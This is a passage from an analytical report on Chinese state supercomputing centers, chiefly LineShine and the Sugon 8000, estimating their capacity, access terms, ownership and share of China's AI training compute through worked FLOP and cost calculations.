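| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, further training in Shenzhen (2026) | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Unclear |
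| Qwen 3, Kimi K3 and the latest GLM (2025–2026) | Unclear | Unclear |

### What silence can prove

Most of the table's right-hand column has no useful information, which limits any conclusion. A developer can name its chips without naming who owns them. For example, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) found that the documentation for OLMo 3, an open American model, is better than its predecessor's on hardware but worse on who provided the computing. The paper checked the documentation of 41 models and model groups for 24 kinds of information about pretraining, the long first stage of training.

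Chinese developers disclose little, and DeepSeek discloses less than it used to. Its first three entries each met 6 of the 24 criteria, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, met 3. Qwen 3 met 5. The sample does not include Kimi or GLM. Islam and Zaman do not treat silence as evidence that a developer did not do something, and a developer's silence about state supercomputers is likewise not evidence that it did not use them.

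Silence still counts for something if a developer would normally have spoken up. Suppose an outsider begins with a 10% guess that a particular leading model was trained at a center, and expects such a fact to become public 70% of the time. If nothing appears, the estimate should fall to:

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) = 3.2%

If such facts become public just 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to 8.2%. These starting figures are illustrative, but they show that the argument's strength depends on how much developers want publicity.

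Ding and Xiao found that Chinese companies proudly advertised training on domestic hardware, and a center that trained a famous model could use it to justify its budget to the province. But seven of the centers are on the US Entity List, so a company that sells abroad or hopes to buy foreign chips has a good reason not to mention working with one of them. Classified work would not be made public at all, and the defense university that builds the Tianhe machines presumably does some.

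Size makes some secrets harder to keep. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This would occupy nearly all of LineShine for about 73 days at the 1.54 exaflop/s of the satellite-image run. Researchers were preparing 14 Gordon Bell projects on LineShine in 2026, so a hidden run of that length would have been hard to fit in. Training a model with 7 billion parameters could occupy the machine for less than a day, and outsiders would have no reason to notice.

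### Poor machines or better alternatives

The shortage of finished models may mean that the supercomputers are bad at training large language models, or that the leading laboratories had better options.

The measured speeds suggest that the machines are a poor fit for AI training. The Shenzhen team reached an MFU of 34.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend chips, more than twice the 15.7% of the satellite-image model on LineShine. BaGuaLu reached about 19% of peak on OceanLight. The comparison is rough because the models and cluster sizes were very different. However, the Ascend team was also training a much larger model than the LineShine team, and it got stable results after a month.

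Supercomputers poorly suited to AI training can still be used for it. Japan's Fugaku, like LineShine, has no GPUs, and it is much slower than LineShine in low precision. Japanese researchers used it to train Fugaku-LLM on about 380 billion tokens, roughly 60% in Japanese, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). They had to reduce communication between nodes. The technology company CyberAgent contributed Japanese text.

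The best evidence for better alternatives is that institutions with some of China's most experienced users of Sunway hardware trained a large model on Nvidia chips instead. Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both took part in BaGuaLu, which appeared in April 2022. Four months later, they and Zhipu released GLM-130B, an open language model that they had trained on Nvidia A100s. The model was not much smaller than GPT-3, so OceanLight could in theory easily have handled the computation.

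After October 2022, US rules made Nvidia's best chips much harder to buy. The known projects on Chinese chips mostly used Ascend rather than Sunway or Tianhe machines, which suggests that easy access to Nvidia had not been the only reason developers weren't using those machines. Ascend has its own training software, and developers can buy the processors and run them in their own data centers. The Chinese company MiniMax told CCTV in August 2026 that it was building its own cluster of domestic chips and expected to finish it that quarter.

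A new cluster in Guangdong shows the preference clearly. In July 2026, a month after LineShine took first place on the TOP500, the city of Shaoguan opened a center with more than 10,000 Ascend accelerators. The provincial newspaper 南方日报 (2026), in *大湾区首个“国芯训国模”万卡智算集群韶关上线*, puts the cost at about 5.5 billion yuan and the FP16 peak at 9 exaflop/s, less than the 10.9 exaflop/s that LineShine already provided in the same province. The new cluster is mainly for developing MoE language models with more than a trillion parameters, and 南方日报 describes it as strategic infrastructure for a national effort.

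The Shaoguan cluster took time to plan and build, and its backers were willing to spend billions of yuan on about the same 16-bit peak as LineShine's. They probably judged that LineShine was the wrong machine for this work, though it may also have been too busy with science. Ascend is not an easy choice either. The newspaper lists missing software routines and unstable training among the problems the cluster's engineers have to solve.

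Both explanations are therefore partly right, and they are closely connected, because laboratories compare a machine with the alternatives available to them. Those alternatives have been faster to program and more efficient to run than Sunway, Tianhe and LineShine. The Sugon 8000 offers a better test of whether poor hardware was the main obstacle, because its accelerators resemble ordinary GPUs and probably support PyTorch. If hardware was the main obstacle, developers should start releasing language models trained at Zhengzhou within a year or two. If they keep training elsewhere, price, access or a wish to control their own clusters probably matters more. The machine had been in service for less than five months by early December 2026, so a long training run could still be under way.

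## Usage records: who gets machine time and on what terms

A supercomputing center measures machine time in core-hours (one processor core for one hour) or, if the machine has accelerator cards, in card-hours. New users usually apply for an account, describe their project and receive a quota, which they either pay for or get as a grant. They submit each program to the center's scheduler with a time limit and the number of processors it needs. The scheduler queues the job until enough suitable processors are free, then starts it and deducts the time from the quota. A program that holds 1,000 cards for ten hours uses 10,000 card-hours of quota, even if the cards spend most of that time waiting for data.

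Current prices and job limits at the individual Chinese centers, including those for LineShine, are hard to find. The fullest public record comes from Zhengzhou, which has two large facilities that are easy to confuse. Zhengzhou University runs the national supercomputing center and its Songshan machine. The much larger Sugon 8000 is at the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, which China News Service (2026) places in the city's Zhengdong New District.

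### State projects and large reservations

In a 2021 contract with a computer-security supplier, Zhengzhou University says its center serves companies, universities and research institutes in Henan and beyond. It lists eight priority fields, including precision medicine, breeding, land management and AI. The university wanted better protection partly because the center was taking on more users, but it did not say how many.

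The province also pays for some of the work. Zhengzhou University's *The First Science and Technology Project for Innovation Ecosystem Construction* (2021) reports that Henan approved 13 projects to bring important applications to the center, with total funding of 43.1 million yuan, or about 3.3 million yuan per project. Such grants give the province a say in what runs on the machine and favor many medium-sized projects over one huge one.

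One team could hold most of a machine for months only if the center reserved it. Time limits are a minor obstacle, because a training program can stop and restart from its last saved copy. Clearing other jobs off the machine is a bigger one. If a center wants to give one team 50,000 cards, and the jobs already on them finish at evenly spread times over the next 24 hours, the cards stand idle for 12 hours on average. That wastes 600,000 card-hours before the team starts. Other users then have to share the rest of the machine until the training ends.

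There is no published record of such a reservation at a Chinese center. The known full-machine runs on LineShine lasted minutes or hours.

### A marketplace called an internet

The National Supercomputing Internet is mainly an online marketplace for computing time. National ministries lead the project, according to *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* (赵, 2026). The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, treats it as a core part of a program to build six national networks, including those for water and energy.

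人民日报 (2026) reports in *国家超算互联网国际节点启动* that the platform opened in April 2024 and now connects more than 30 state supercomputing and AI computing centers. On its website, SCNet, customers can buy AI and simulation services, storage, virtual servers or whole physical servers. Outside merchants also sell software, models and data there.

A customer who picks a particular kind of server has already largely matched the job to a machine. For other jobs, scheduling software has to find a cluster with the right type of processor and enough free capacity, preferably close to the customer's data. Sugon, which develops such software, told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that its scheduler can manage 100,000 cards and start more than 10,000 tasks a second. Any scheduler is limited to compatible hardware, since a program compiled for a Sunway processor, for example, will not run on a Hygon accelerator.

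Chinese media usually describe the platform as a pool of more than 3.5 million CPU cores and 250,000 accelerator cards. People's Daily (人民日报) adds that over 99% of the computing power is domestic. The newspaper gave the same core and card totals in July and December 2026, so either the pool did not grow or the totals were not updated.

For ordinary training, the size of the largest single cluster also matters far more than the size of the pool, because sending gradients between cities is slow. A dense model with 100 billion parameters produces 200 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients at every training step. Sending them to another city over a 100 Gb/s line would take at least 16 seconds, often longer than the step itself. Developers can exchange gradients less often, but this changes how the model learns.

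The user figures are large but not very informative, since most users presumably have no interest in training a large model. The platform had over 1.4 million users in July and nearly 2 million in October. By October it also had more than 880 merchants and had completed 288 million jobs since opening, or roughly 315,000 a day. Its chief engineer, Guo Qing, told People's Daily that the users range from secondary school students to professional researchers.

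### The price of a card-hour

When the core node opened in July 2026, the platform offered every new user a free package of 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens of model use and 500 gigabytes of storage. 赵 reports that the package is worth 1,000 yuan. If that figure is based on the platform's normal prices, a card-hour costs less than 5 yuan, because the 1,000 yuan also covers the tokens and storage.

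Users can earn another 20 card-hours for filling in a research profile and 20 for each friend they invite, up to 1,000. Teams that submit examples of their AI work can apply for as many as 1,000 cards, though it is unclear for how long.

The starter allowance is enough to run one card for about eight days, which is generous for a student but too little to train a large model. A developer who needs thousands of cards has to negotiate, and no contract or price for a purchase of that size appears to be public.

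### How Sugon built the Sugon 8000

The most detailed account of the hardware is in Sugon's reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), written in May to answer questions about a planned bond issue. Sugon packs 640 cards into a cabinet and joins 10,240 cards into a cluster with a peak of more than 5 exaflop/s. It does not state the number format, but such claims usually assume 16 bits. At 16 bits, each card would have a peak of about 488 teraflop/s, roughly half that of an H100.

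Sugon put three of these clusters into trial operation at the Zhengzhou node in February 2026 and expanded the installation to 60,000 cards in April. In May it still described the installation as six clusters of about 10,000 cards each. It announced the full 100,000 cards on July 10.

Sugon's own network connects the cards at 400 Gb/s. 杨 (2026) reports in *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (China Securities Journal) that the delay between endpoints is 0.9 microseconds and that one network can connect more than 110,000 cards.

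Sugon cools the computing equipment by submerging it in a fluorinated liquid that boils at about 50°C, below the equipment's running temperature of 80 to 90°C. The vapor carries heat to a condenser, where it turns back into liquid and returns to the tank. Sugon reports that the site uses only 4% more electricity than the computers themselves, compared with tens of percent more at many air-cooled data centers.

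Hygon almost certainly made the accelerators. Sugon's launch announcement, reproduced in 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), names Hygon first among the suppliers of domestic chips but does not specify which parts it made. Sugon states in a disclosure printed by 中国证券报 (2026) that Hygon supplies both processors and accelerators for Sugon's servers.

Each of the machine's cards supports every number format from FP64 down to 8-bit integers, which is not true of many AI clusters. The operator can therefore run a weather model on a card in the morning and a language model on the same card in the afternoon.

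The number of cards working in the summer is slightly uncertain. Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026) reported that the node could offer customers more than 100,000 cards. Three weeks later the planning agency spoke of "tens of thousands" of domestic AI chips in stable operation. Its spokesperson may have been imprecise, or some of the cards may have been installed but not yet in regular use.

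### What 150,000 jobs a day can hide

The Sugon 8000 reached full load in its first week, according to 人民日报, and processed more than 150,000 jobs a day on average. On its busiest day it processed over 500,000. If all 100,000 cards were in use around the clock, the average job was tiny:

100,000 cards × 24 hours ÷ 150,000 jobs = 16 card-hours per job

On the busiest day, jobs averaged at most 4.8 card-hours. If only 60,000 cards were in service, the weekly average falls to 9.6 card-hours. Some jobs may also have run only on ordinary processors, and it is unclear whether a request to a language model counts as a job.

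These averages do not rule out large training runs. A run on 10,000 cards uses a tenth of the machine but counts as one job, or a few if it restarts. If six such runs had taken up 60,000 cards that week, the other 150,000 jobs could still have averaged 6.4 card-hours each on the remaining 40,000 cards. The job count shows that many people used the machine for small tasks, but not what share of the machine's time those tasks took.

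The table compares amounts of computing. The two training rows assume cards with a peak of 488 teraflop/s and a guessed MFU of 30%, a little below the Shenzhen team's 34.9% on Ascend chips. The costs assume 5 yuan per card-hour, an upper estimate of the retail price.

| Use | Card-hours | Time on all 100,000 cards | Cost at 5 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average job in the first week | 16 | 0.6 seconds | 80 yuan |
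| Free starter allowance | 200 | 7 seconds | 1,000 yuan |
| Model with 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 159,000 | 1.6 hours | 0.8 million yuan |
| Model needing as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.4 million | 7.7 days | 92 million yuan |

Training a modest language model would barely change the machine's usage statistics. A big AI company could easily afford the largest job in the table, but that job would cost more than twice what Henan gave all 13 projects at the Zhengzhou center combined.

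One cluster of 10,240 cards, a tenth of the machine, could do the arithmetic for training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 75 days. The operator could reserve that cluster for such a company and leave the rest to other users.

### A claim of finished training runs

Some companies may have rented part of the machine in this way. Li Bin, a senior vice president at Sugon, told 杨 in July that leading Chinese AI companies had worked with Sugon to fully pretrain new models on about 10,000 of the machine's cards. These included language models and world models, which predict how a scene will change. If he is right, the Sugon 8000 differs from LineShine, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, since no publication shows that a model has been fully pretrained on any of them.

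The claim is hard to check because Li named no company or model and gave no token counts, and "full pretraining" could describe anything from a small test model to a commercial flagship. The timing is at least possible, because Sugon had run clusters of this size in Zhengzhou since February, and five months is long enough for a 75-day run.

Li also told 杨 it was regrettable that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He said engineering problems remain and performance would be hard to raise even if a developer got the whole machine. Admitting this limitation makes Li more convincing, because a salesman has little reason to invent one. The limitation also fits results on LineShine, where efficiency fell once each chip had too little work. Sugon plans to work with model developers on their algorithms.

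Simulations already use the whole Sugon 8000. By October, developers had optimized more than 300 applications for it and run over 20 of them on the full system, according to *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026). 赵's examples are scientific and include a simulation of 3.16 trillion atoms, a turbulence model with 328 trillion grid cells and a simulation of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

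Neither Sugon nor the platform appears to have published the share of card-hours that goes to AI. The showcased work suggests that the machine is used mainly for science, but this may be misleading because AI companies have less reason than scientists to publicize their runs.

### Full load without an independent witness

The operator did not define "full load." It can mean that the scheduler has assigned every card to a job, even if some cards are waiting for data, or that every card is calculating. An opening week is also a poor guide to normal use, because engineers are still running tests and new users are trying out their free hours.

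Free hours could account for a large part of the demand, so a machine could be full without having many paying customers. The platform gained about 600,000 users between July and October. If each had used the full 200 card-hours, they would have consumed 120 million card-hours, equal to 50 days of the entire Sugon 8000's capacity. Most people who open a free account probably use only a little of the allowance, and some may have used cards at other centers.

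The numbers in the press come mostly from Sugon and the platform, and they don't always agree. Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026) reports nearly 200 industry applications and more than 500 large models. 赵 and other reporters give over 300 applications, while Li said in July that more than 400 models were available for inference. 人民日报 reports that the machine was assembled to within 0.05 millimeters, while 赵 gives 0.2 millimeters. Changing definitions may explain some of these differences, but the differences suggest that reporters repeated the company's figures without checking them.

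Sugon's reply to the stock exchange deserves more trust, because Sugon's chairman and underwriter both had to vouch for it. Even so, it gives two different totals for the AI computing capacity that Sugon has helped build and run across China, more than 30 exaflop/s in one passage and more than 10 in another. The passage with the lower total mentions only the 30,000 cards installed in Zhengzhou by February, so it is probably older text that nobody updated.

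Outside evidence of idle machines is also missing. Yang asked Li about fears that China had built too much computing capacity. Li said demand had become very large since AI agents took off in 2026 and that he did not see a bubble, though he acknowledged that some people might be exaggerating. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Henan aims to keep at least 70% of the Zhengzhou center's resources in use, but that goal does not show how much is actually used. A breakdown of card-hours by job size and paying customer would settle most of these questions, but the operator has not published one.

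### The missing name of the owner

Sugon designed and built the Sugon 8000 but may not own it. In its reply to the exchange, the company calls itself the builder of the clusters at the Zhengzhou node. It says it intends to sell its next generation of clusters to large internet companies and to the builders and operators of national supercomputing centers. None of the announcements or filings names an owner.

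Sugon's accounts make it look unlikely that the company owns the Sugon 8000. It spent 917 million yuan on fixed and other long-term assets in 2025, for all its businesses. Its total assets had grown by another 2.26 billion yuan by the end of June, according to the unaudited half-year accounts of Sugon (中科曙光, 2026). Even if both sums had gone entirely into the Sugon 8000, that would be only about 32,000 yuan per card. The Ascend center in Shaoguan cost about 550,000 yuan per accelerator, including everything else on the site. Sugon's cards are probably cheaper, but not by a factor of 17.

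This evidence is incomplete because Sugon makes servers and could have assembled part of the machine from parts already in stock. Moving those parts from inventory to fixed assets would leave total assets unchanged, and their purchase would not appear as capital spending. The accounts do not show a clear sale either. Revenue in the first half of 2026 rose by 1.6 billion yuan from a year earlier to 7.47 billion, but the increase could have come from any of Sugon's products.

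Sugon's spending plans also suggest that it does not intend to own several large systems. It told the exchange that it expected to invest about 4.6 billion yuan over three years in offices, factories, equipment and acquisitions, apart from the projects that the bond would finance. Two months later it announced a second system with 100,000 cards, to be built with the Beijing-based AI for Science Institute. Owning several machines of that size would presumably require a larger budget.

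Judging from Sugon's accounts and the governor's part in the opening, the owner is most likely a public body or a project company backed by public money, perhaps one set up by Henan or Zhengzhou. It could also be a private investor or a leasing company.

Zhengzhou University is a less likely candidate. It signs contracts for the national center, but nothing connects it to the core node's finances. When the platform connected to a regional computing network in October 2024, a manager from the national center attended as an outside speaker, according to 郑州晚报 (2024). The Sugon 8000 apparently does not have the title of national supercomputing center.

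The node includes more than the Sugon 8000. Global Times describes it as a project for managing the whole platform, scheduling resources and connecting buyers with sellers, with an incubator for new companies. One organization could own the building and the machine while another runs the marketplace.

### State supercomputing or commercial cloud

The state plays a substantial part. Ministries sponsor the platform, and the planning agency presents the node as a major national project. Public research money also helped create the machine, since Sugon lists the development of the "Sugon 8000 high-performance computer system" as a national research project from 2021. School pupils can get 200 free card-hours, an offer few commercial clouds would make in the hope of building up a domestic computing industry.

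Computing time is sold commercially, however, through a catalogue, with referral bonuses and a discount on the first purchase. Sugon Intelligent Computing, part of the Sugon business, has a flagship store on SCNet and develops software agents for the platform's users. People's Daily reports that a new international node in Hainan is meant to help Chinese AI products and services find customers abroad.

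Sugon can earn money from the clusters it builds, the services it sells on the platform, and its stake in Hygon. It valued that stake at 7.03 billion yuan at the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of its long-term equity investments. Sugon is publicly traded, so its managers answer to shareholders as well as to the ministries. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that Sugon exhibited the Sugon 8000 beside systems from Huawei and Lenovo at an AI conference in Shanghai in July.

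The Sugon 8000 is in effect a state-sponsored commercial cloud, and developers use it much like any other rented cluster. The state's influence matters most when the machine is full and someone has to choose whether a weather service or an AI company gets the next 10,000 cards. The platform has published no rule for deciding who gets priority in that situation.

State-sponsored computing in Zhengzhou uses accelerators from Hygon, which also sells them on the commercial market. If Hygon's output is limited, some of the 100,000 cards there would otherwise have gone to companies that run their own clusters.

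## Capacity estimates: state supercomputers beside commercial AI clusters

The Sugon 8000's 100,000 accelerators have roughly two to four times the peak 16-bit performance of all the titled national centers combined, but only about 2% of the AI computing power that the Chinese government reports for the whole country. Comparisons between such different machines usually use the H100-equivalent, which is a machine's peak 16-bit performance divided by the 989 teraflop/s of one Nvidia H100.

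| Machine | 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | H100-equivalents | Training speed, exaflop/s | H100s that would match this speed at 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-3 | 3.6 | 3,600 | – | – |
| OceanLight | 5.7 | 5,700 | 1.0, measured | 2,500 |
| LineShine | 9.8 | 9,900 | 1.54, measured | 3,900 |
| CNIS | 21.2 | 21,400 | 6.4, assuming 30% MFU | 16,000 |
| Sugon 8000 | 49 | 49,000 | 15, assuming 30% MFU | 37,000 |

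LineShine's row covers the 20,480 nodes used in the training experiments. The 22,680 nodes used in its benchmark run amount to about 11,000 H100-equivalents. CNIS is probably part of the Sugon 8000, so adding the last two rows would count the same accelerators twice.

### Identifying the Sugon 8000's card

The figure for the Sugon 8000 is the least certain because Sugon has not named the accelerator model. Hygon probably makes it. The Chinese broker Soochow Securities describes Hygon's accelerators as the computing core of Sugon's "supernodes", the cabinets of tightly linked cards that Sugon combines into large clusters.

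The table uses 488 teraflop/s per card, which is implied by Sugon's figure for a 10,240-card cluster. That figure has no stated number format, but it is probably 16-bit. The CNIS accelerator's FP16 peak is 470 teraflop/s, 4% less, so the two cards are probably the same or closely related. If Sugon's figure were 8-bit, the whole machine would have only about 25,000 H100-equivalents.

*依托国家超算互联网核心节点 筑牢数智河南底座* (大象新闻, 2026) compares the machine's peak to all of humanity calculating for 200 years, a publicity claim that provides a rough check. If 8.2 billion people each did one operation per second, they would complete about 5.2 × 10^19 operations in that time. The machine would match that total in one second at 52 exaflop/s.

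The cards may not all be the same, however. The technology news service 快科技 reports that the design lets an operator mix accelerators from several Chinese brands. If the Zhengzhou system mixes them, 488 teraflop/s is at best an average across the cards.

### From peak speed to useful work

LineShine's peak speed overstates its performance in practice. Zhang and colleagues sustained 1.54 exaflop/s on it in the satellite-image run, about what 3,900 H100s would deliver at an MFU of 40%. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3's size and GPU-hours, which allow a second comparison. Each H800 used to train that model did about 327 teraflop/s of the arithmetic the model required, so LineShine's sustained speed equals that of about 4,700 H800s. That is more than twice as many as DeepSeek would have needed to train the model in two months.

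The difference in electricity use is larger. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 3,900 H100s need around 5 megawatts. LineShine draws 42 megawatts when running its main benchmark. If it draws about as much in training, it uses roughly eight times as much electricity as the H100s for the same work.

Clusters of Chinese AI accelerators also outperform LineShine. The Ascend cluster in Shaoguan has an FP16 peak of 9 exaflop/s. At the 34.9% MFU that the Shenzhen team reached on about 1,000 Ascend chips, it would sustain 3.1 exaflop/s, twice LineShine's measured speed. Efficiency usually falls as clusters grow, so the real advantage may be smaller. A 10,240-card cluster in Zhengzhou would match LineShine at an MFU of about 31%.

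The 30% utilization assumed for CNIS and the Sugon 8000 is a guess. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* reports that CNIS reached 36% of its FP32 peak in materials training, but the much faster FP16 units are harder to keep busy. The estimate that the Sugon 8000 is equivalent to 37,000 H100s makes sense only if the machine trains several models at once, because no large model yet runs on all 100,000 cards.

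### How long a full training run would take

Dividing a model's total arithmetic, 6 × N × D, by a machine's sustained speed gives the training time.

DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and LineShine would need:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 1.54 × 10^18 = 2.1 million seconds, or about 25 days

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, needed 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula. The last row of the table is for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about what the research institute Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI.

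| Training run | FLOP | OceanLight, 1.0 exaflop/s | LineShine, 1.54 exaflop/s | CNIS, 30% MFU | Sugon 8000, 30% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 38 days | 25 days | 6 days | 2.6 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 112 days | 73 days | 18 days | 7.7 days |
| A model on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 16 years | 10 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |

These times are optimistic because they assume that one team has the whole machine, that nothing fails, and that a large MoE language model trains as fast as the models in the experiments. If a language model's MFU on LineShine were half that of the satellite-image model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about five months to train.

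The times also cover only the final pretraining run. A laboratory needs more computing before that run to test designs, and after it to train the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

LineShine could in principle train a leading Chinese model of 2024 in a month, and a leading open model of 2026 in about three months. Neither LineShine nor OceanLight could feasibly train a model on the scale of Grok 4. The Sugon 8000 could train one in about a year, but only if developers get a single model to run efficiently on all its cards.

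### What the national total includes

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a total for "intelligent computing", its term for computing power meant for AI. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that this total reached 2,592 exaflop/s at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. If this is a 16-bit figure, it equals the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s.

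That total is large but physically plausible. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including servers, 2.6 million H100s would draw about 3.3 gigawatts, and Chinese chips would generally need more. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers. Much of that capacity may still be unbuilt, so this comparison can rule out only an absurdly high total.

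The growth figures are harder to reconcile. The ministry's growth rate implies a capacity of about 1,050 exaflop/s in September 2025. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports 1,590 for the end of 2025, but that figure comes from another agency, the National Data Administration. China Daily gives 2,185 for the end of June 2026. On these figures, China added around 540 exaflop/s in the last quarter of 2025 but only about 600 in the following half-year. Construction may have slowed that much, or the two agencies may count differently.

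A bigger problem is that the announcements do not state the number format. For example, the 1,024 chips in Huawei's new Ascend 950 system provide 1 exaflop/s in FP8 and 2 in FP4, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. If the speed halves again in 16-bit formats, as it does on many AI chips, the system has about 500 H100-equivalents. Dividing the FP4 figure by the H100's 16-bit peak would instead give about 2,000.

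The most natural reading is that the total of 2,592 exaflop/s refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but this is an assumption. Officials add up figures from many operators, and each operator has a reason to report its largest number. If all of them reported FP8 figures, the true 16-bit total would be about half as large. The true total could also be higher than 2,592 exaflop/s, because some Chinese statistics convert everything to FP32, in which AI chips are much slower.

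Such capacity figures are hard to add up, as Henan's show. In September 2026, 大象新闻 put the province's total at 60 exaflop/s. The Sugon 8000 has about 49 exaflop/s, and the same report credits a China Unicom data center in Henan with more than 20, so these two sites alone exceed the provincial total. The province may not yet have counted all of Sugon's cards, or the figures may use different number formats.

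Totals built from press reports also risk double counting. Sugon can list the Zhengzhou cards among the systems it has built, Henan can list them as provincial capacity, and the National Supercomputing Internet can list them as part of its pool. CNIS can look like a fourth machine. Adding these listings together could turn 49 exaflop/s into more than 150. The ministry may avoid this by collecting data from each facility, but it does not explain its method in its announcements.

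### Companies, cities and American clusters

Current cluster sizes for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three of China's largest buyers of AI computing, are hard to find, but spending gives a rough sense of scale. In February 2025, Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Shaoguan center cost about 5.5 billion yuan for 9 exaflop/s. At that price, Alibaba's budget would buy around 620 exaflop/s, equal to 57 LineShines or nearly 13 Sugon 8000s. This is an upper limit because the budget also has to cover ordinary servers and other equipment, but a quarter of it would still buy three times the Sugon 8000's peak.

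The state also has computing capacity outside the national supercomputing centers. *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025), an announcement on the Beijing government's website, reports that a city platform had passed 10 exaflop/s in March 2025, about as much as LineShine if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. The platform's stated purpose is to train and run models with trillions of parameters. China Mobile, which is state-owned, has contracted for data centers with more than 160 times LineShine's power use. The supercomputing centers are therefore a small part of the AI hardware available even to the state.

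American companies have much larger single clusters. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI's Colossus is believed to peak at 497.9 exaflop/s, again without giving the number format. That is about 500,000 H100-equivalents if the figure is 16-bit and 250,000 if it is 8-bit. Either way, Colossus has at least five times the peak of the Sugon 8000 and at least 20 times that of LineShine. Henan Daily's *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (2026) wrongly calls the Sugon 8000 the world's only single cluster with 100,000 cards; Colossus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

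The total AI computing capacity of the United States and China is harder to compare. In 2025, Epoch AI surveyed AI clusters and found that about 75% of the performance it could trace was in the United States and 15% was in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and both countries have added a lot of capacity since. Global Times also ranks China second.

### The centers' share of China's AI compute

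The centers' share depends on which machines count as state supercomputers. A narrow definition includes only machines at centers with the national title. LineShine clearly qualifies. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 might, but their locations are uncertain.

The older machines at Guangzhou, Wuxi, Changsha, Zhengzhou, Kunshan and Chengdu have a combined stated peak of about 0.93 exaflop/s, mostly in FP64. Their 16-bit speeds are largely unknown. The low estimate assumes no speedup from 16-bit formats, and the high estimate a fourfold speedup, like that of the newer Sunway chip.

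A wide definition adds the National Supercomputing Internet, whose pool People's Daily puts at 250,000 accelerator cards and 3.5 million CPU cores. The announcements do not mention it, but this pool cannot include all of LineShine, which alone has 13.8 million cores, or all of OceanLight, which has even more. The wide estimates therefore add these machines to the pool.

The types of most of the cards are unknown. Both wide estimates assume the 250,000 cards include the Sugon 8000's 100,000, at 488 teraflop/s each. The low estimate assumes 100 teraflop/s for each of the other 150,000, about half the speed of Hygon's K100 AI, because many probably come from older installations. The high estimate assumes these 150,000 cards are as fast as the ones in Zhengzhou, which is generous.

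| Definition | Machines counted | 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | H100-equivalents | Share of 2,592 exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, low | LineShine and the older machines | 12 | 12,000 | 0.5% |
| Narrow, high | The same, plus OceanLight and Tianhe-3 | 24 | 24,000 | 0.9% |
| Wide, low | The platform's cards and LineShine | 75 | 76,000 | 2.9% |
| Wide, high | The platform's cards, LineShine, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 | 142 | 144,000 | 5.5% |

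The titled centers thus have 0.5% to 1% of China's AI compute, and the wider state-sponsored system has about 3% to 5.5%. Tianhe Xingyi, whose specifications are unknown, could raise the estimate for the titled centers unless it is the same machine as Tianhe-3. To raise the upper end of that estimate to 5%, it would need a 16-bit peak of more than 100 exaflop/s, far beyond any known Tianhe machine.

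The number format of the national total is unknown, which is a bigger source of error. If the ministry's total consists entirely of FP8 figures, every share doubles, to at most 1.8% under the narrow definition and 11% under the wide one. The ministry may also exclude supercomputers from its AI total, since Chinese statistics usually list them separately, but adding them would lower the highest share only from 5.5% to 5.2%.

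The national supercomputing centers account for an even smaller share of China's useful training capacity than of its peak computing capacity. LineShine has 0.4% of the national peak, but its measured 1.54 exaflop/s would be only about 0.15% of the country's potential training speed if the rest of China's AI hardware could average 40% model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

The supercomputers' share of China's total computing capacity is also shrinking. The total grew by 407 exaflop/s from the end of June to the end of September 2026, or 4.4 exaflop/s a day. At that pace, the country adds the equivalent of LineShine's peak every two and a half days and the Sugon 8000's every eleven. Sugon and the AI for Science Institute are developing a second system with 100,000 cards, but if China reaches the government's 2030 target of 9,800 exaflop/s, that system and the Sugon 8000 together would make up only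 about 1% of the total.

### Whether a small share can still matter

Supporters can point out that the centers' new machines use Chinese chips, which no foreign government can withhold. More than 99% of the platform's computing power comes from Chinese chips, so its share of China's AI compute on such chips must be higher than its share of the total. If half of the national total came from Chinese chips, the wide share would rise to between 6% and 11%.

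That would be a substantial contribution unless the chips displaced accelerators that companies would have bought. Such displacement would be worse in LineShine's case, because Shaoguan's cluster of just over 10,000 accelerators would do twice as much training as LineShine's 45,360 LX2 processors. For AI, the LX2 would then be a poor use of scarce manufacturing capacity, though it makes LineShine the world's fastest machine for FP64 simulation.

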